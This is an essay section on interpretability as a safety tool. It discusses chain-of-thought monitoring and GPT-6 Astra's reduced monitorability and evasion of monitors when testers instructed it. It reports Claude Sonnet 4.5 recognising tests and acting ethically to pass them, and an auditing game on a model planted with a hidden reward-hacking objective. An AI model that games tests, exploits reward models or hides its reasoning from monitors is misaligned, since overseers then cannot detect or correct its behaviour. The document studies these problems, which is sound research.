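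In 21,272 runs with clues of that harder kind, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the model shows every step of the calculation, even though it invented the dream. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

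An inspector may not need the stricter standard. METR gave another language model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. But if clue use were rare, say one run in 100, nearly four in five of its alarms would be false. In 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376.

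METR used models from 2025 and an unusual prompt that made them rely on the clues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 mostly newer models with simpler prompts. When hints were easy, models followed them without mentioning them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers by chance. When hints required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points.

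However, which tasks need written steps depends on the model. Most of the models Dhoot tested had to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without writing anything. If more capable models can do more tasks this way, there will be fewer tasks on which their text has to be informative. So far, models usually write out their steps even when they don't need to, but Dhoot regards this as a habit that different training could remove.

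### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Laboratories already rely on chains of thought to supervise their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the company monitors everything the model does when used inside OpenAI, including its chains of thought. OpenAI runs a parallel system when outside customers use Astra with tools.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought contains less of this information than Sol's. Astra also has more control over what it writes there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

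OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit METR's results. But the system card also reports a "substantial" decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, in a passage quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

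Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better behaviour, and its other alignment tests support that interpretation. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied on chains of thought, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its chains of thought revealed less.

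OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, though keeping that reasoning monitorable remains one of its research goals. Some outside experts doubt that the industry will keep it monitorable. Fortune (2026) reports their alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. The experts feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

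## Safety as the reason for explanation, and the dispute over whether it works

The experts who fear losing readable chains of thought want explanations that help safety researchers tell whether a model that has passed every test did so for reasons that will still hold after release. DARPA did not ask for this. It wanted explanations to help an analyst decide whether to rely on a single output, such as a report that two trucks were loading.

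Suppose a tester asks two models for help breaking into a bank's computers, and both refuse. The first refuses all such requests, while the second refuses only because it has recognised a test and would help a real customer. Their answers could match word for word, and a feature attribution could highlight the same words in the request. Since both refusals are correct, the issue is how each model will behave in conversations that nobody has tried yet, rather than whether trust in this one answer is appropriate.

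### From a second chance to a brain scan

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) records an early version of this motive. Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah mainly hoped that developers would audit a model before releasing it, by looking inside it to see what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the goal they intended, they would throw it away and train another.

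Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network misclassified. This restriction makes the game relevant to safety, because nobody can study mistakes that a model has not made yet.

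Olah also hoped that developers could use the tools during training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way. He and his co-authors already saw the danger that training a model to look right in a tool may produce one that fools the tool. Hubinger had a similar reservation about auditing. He expected it to help a good deal as long as the model was not actively deceiving the tools, but deception is the case that worries safety researchers most.

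In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a check-up for AI models comparable to an MRI scan. It would probably find any tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these figures, such diagnosis could easily come too late, and he described the situation as a race. He proposed, among other things, restricting chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead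 to work on interpretability.

### A model that recognised its tests

The case for this research rests on four premises:

1. A capable model may behave differently when it matters from how it behaves in tests.
2. Tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.
3. The model's internal structure can reveal the difference.
4. Methods for reading that structure can become reliable in time.

The risk of deception and power-seeking was largely theoretical when Amodei wrote his essay. He conceded that nobody had solid evidence of either in realistic conditions. Models had lied in experiments, but only after researchers had guided their training in a somewhat artificial way. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable.

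Better evidence came later that year from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

A team led by Jack Lindsey then used a steering vector, a pattern of activations that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal state. They obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the pattern for "this is a test", the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. This use of internal evidence is important because it changed the result of a safety test on a model that Anthropic was about to release.

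The 8% is only a rough measure of how the model behaves when it detects no test. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because tampering with activations can itself cause bad behaviour. DeepMind's researchers call this side effect a core difficulty of such experiments. One way to check for it is to subtract unrelated patterns of the same size and see whether the model also misbehaves.

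### What more testing can do

Rare faults are hard to catch by testing. If a model misbehaved at random in one conversation out of 100,000, it would pass 1,000 tests 99% of the time. A million tests would almost certainly expose the fault, but a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass them all. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable.

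Developers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. Google DeepMind's researchers say that better data or further training can often solve a problem without anyone looking inside the model, but they think it will be very difficult, at least in the long term, to make tests realistic enough. Testers can also read the chain of thought, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that it may become less informative.

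A more awkward objection is that internal evidence cannot rule out deception either. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) pointed out that, to be certain of any answer about a model, a researcher would have to account for the whole model and show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds on a circle, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He once saw interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argues against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025).

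The second premise is therefore true, but it shows only that behavioural tests need to be supplemented. Internal evidence can do that without being conclusive, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

### Looking for a planted objective

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Sam Marks reported playing Olah's auditing game with a language model. One group trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever reward models would rate highly, even by exploiting their errors. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

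According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But their success doesn't show that they needed the tools, because they could also search the training data. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning instead of its exact words, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised, and that this should make people think interpretability somewhat less important.

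As in DARPA's StarCraft experiment, people had planted the fault. The teams' success in finding it also does not show how often they would report a hidden goal in a model that had none. An auditor who raises false alarms would be of little use to a company deciding which models to release.

Still, the game is a much better test than asking whether an explanation seems illuminating. The teams could fail, and one did.

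### Detecting harmful intent

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published a less encouraging result. Much of the field had used sparse autoencoders to try to list a model's features, but nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. The team therefore asked whether autoencoders could beat simpler tools at a useful task, detecting when a user intends harm.

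The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected the second probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because limiting it to a few meaningful features should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

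They fitted the probes to 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

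Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the new collections, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher at least 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The autoencoder had also lost some of the information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score on the new prompts fell by 4.8 percentage points. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced the drop only to 3.9 points.

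Autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of training prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless group contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the main comparison, and they acknowledge that doing so slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders, because the correction also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, achieved similar results with simple methods when they looked for such accidental patterns.

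The team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' disappointments. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later supported their doubts by testing four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct much of its input without finding most of its true features.

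### What the probe result shows

Marks disputed DeepMind's interpretation, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce probes that generalise better. He said the experiment tested a different question, whether a classifier improves when it depends on a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can do it and they can't. He added that the experiment was one of several reasons for the change of course.

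Another commenter pointed out that the labels came from people. The model might have its own concept of harm that agrees with the human one in 98% of cases. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe fitted to the human labels, even though it described the model better. The commenter suggested having both methods predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse. This seems a fairer test of an explanation, though DeepMind's test is better for someone who only wants to detect harm.

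A linear probe can be good at detecting harmful intent, but it explains little about how the model works. It shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not whether or how the model uses that information. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests but much harder to collect for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

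Marks gives an example of the difficulty. A model might answer questions with what it represents as true, or with what it expects the person to believe is true. The two answers differ only when the people who label the training answers are mistaken, and then they mark the second one correct. Their labels therefore can't be used to train a probe to separate the honest mechanism from the flattering one, but a researcher who could identify both mechanisms inside the model might be able to separate them.

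A commenter doubted that this would arise often, since people could put as much effort into better data as into interpretability. That should work for questions that an expert can settle. Better data is less help with questions that no human can answer reliably, which are the ones where people would most want to rely on a more capable model.

### Can an explanation be short enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott attack the third premise more broadly. They compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists don't predict a storm by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that researchers can explain a model from its smallest parts up.

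They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, which is over a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They add that the description will leave out the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

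Olah had already answered part of this in 2019. According to Hubinger, he expected a full explanation of a network to be enormous, perhaps as long as the Linux source code, but still faithful and understandable piece by piece. The argument from size also applies only to explanations of the whole model. A question such as "did it recognise this as a test?" has a yes-or-no answer, and a short answer about one mechanism doesn't imply that a short program could replace the model. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because explaining most of a model doesn't tell a researcher what the rest does.

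Hendrycks and Hiscott list interpretability methods that disappointed after early excitement. In one example from 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

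This was too harsh even in May 2025, given the audit two months earlier, and the Sonnet 4.5 case has since made it harder to defend. But that case also supports the alternative they recommend, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as steering vectors, and does not try to trace circuits. They therefore object to building explanations up from small parts, but not to looking inside models, and they accept a weaker form of the third premise.

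### The pragmatic turn

People within AI safety had already questioned whether interpretability was useful. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) objected that most mechanistic work was not yet meant to be useful. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team had found progress disappointing, and the obstacles it listed included persistent error in autoencoders' reconstructions and backup mechanisms that made the results of interventions hard to interpret.

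The team now starts from a problem that matters for advanced AI, such as models behaving differently when they are being tested, and looks for a version of it in a current model. It tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. For Sonnet 4.5, the vector from one pair of prompts did better than anything built from autoencoders. Google DeepMind's researchers admit that success on such a task can mislead. A lie detector might pass its test by catching models that state outright that they should lie, but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

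*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of full understanding. The author compares it to finding a fault in a program with a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect everything instead of printing a few values at a time, and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. The author also argues that future models will differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

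The essay offers some evidence of progress. In 2022 the best-known circuit for a simple behaviour in a language model contained more than two dozen attention heads. Researchers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, each of which is a small fraction of a head. The newer circuits, however, come from small models that OpenAI trained from scratch with most of their weights at zero. The author expects that the method could extend to ordinary models but has not shown this. The essay also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

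The best reason to keep trying may be one a commenter gave, that a deeper account of the mechanism might be harder to fool than a simple internal signal, and would help developers see what had gone wrong when a signal failed. When developers use a simple signal to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models in which the signal looks good, whatever else is going on. Olah had earlier raised this worry about fooling the tool.

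It is also uncertain whether the work will get easier as models improve. Olah thought better networks had clearer concepts, and he found a 2014 image network easier to interpret than one from 2012. But he expected interpretation to stop getting easier at around human level, after which networks would use concepts that were still clear but alien to people. If he was right, the methods could begin to fail when safety researchers most needed them.

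Nanda takes a middle position. In an interview that Wiblin (2025) published, he said that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people to "muddle through" when combined with other methods. This is a reasonable use of imperfect evidence, although a model's rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the concepts that the methods miss. One planted objective and one corrected safety test are real successes, but they fall well short of Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems, so the fourth premise remains unproven.

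### Did safety change the field?

One could tell this history as a takeover, in which safety researchers gave explanation a new purpose and the old one faded. The word "mechanistic" encourages this reading, but people use it in several ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found it applied to

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
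- work by one particular community, which grew out of AI safety
- all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. This was a change of direction in image recognition, but researchers in language processing had been studying neurons, attention and probes since about 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018, well before Olah's colleagues turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the two groups so divided that they sorted papers by their lead authors' backgrounds and contacts. They add that established researchers now have financial and social reasons to adopt the newcomers' label.

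The conclusion to draw from DeepMind's experiment depends on what "mechanistic" means. If the word covers any work on a model's internals, then a mechanistic method won, because a linear probe reads activations, but the probe does not qualify if the word requires a causal account. Marks does not count a probe used only to classify as interpretability. A newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay added to the confusion by reporting that DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability lower priority, when the team had at the time cut back only its fundamental work on autoencoders.

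The shift towards mechanisms also had causes other than safety. Davies and Khakzar point out that researchers began studying neurons at about the same time as saliency maps. Attribution spread faster because most networks then were classifiers, and people wanted to know why a classifier had given a particular answer. General-purpose language models made it more natural to ask what the model had learned. That question would probably have attracted researchers even if nobody had worried about deception.

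Research for other purposes continued on a much larger scale. In a rough search of one database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications from 2024 on interpretable machine learning and only 23 on mechanistic interpretability. The second figure is certainly too low, because much of that work appears on blogs, but the true number would have to be about forty times higher to match the first. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, like Rabiza, treat mechanistic interpretability as one part of XAI. Safety researchers brought the field money, attention and an additional purpose, but did not replace its existing ones.

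### Explanations that the law requires

People affected by a decision still want to know the reasons for it, and the law sometimes entitles them to an explanation. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders cannot use a model they cannot explain because the law requires explainable decisions. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that organisations base on AI systems for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

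The right may have little practical effect for now. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

Someone refused a bank loan needs to know which facts about her counted against her, whether they were correct, and what she could change. A circuit would be of little use to her. Attribution, or changing a fact and running the model again, is better suited to these questions. But a legal duty to explain does not make an explanation reliable, and the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP scores would apply to any SHAP scores she was given.
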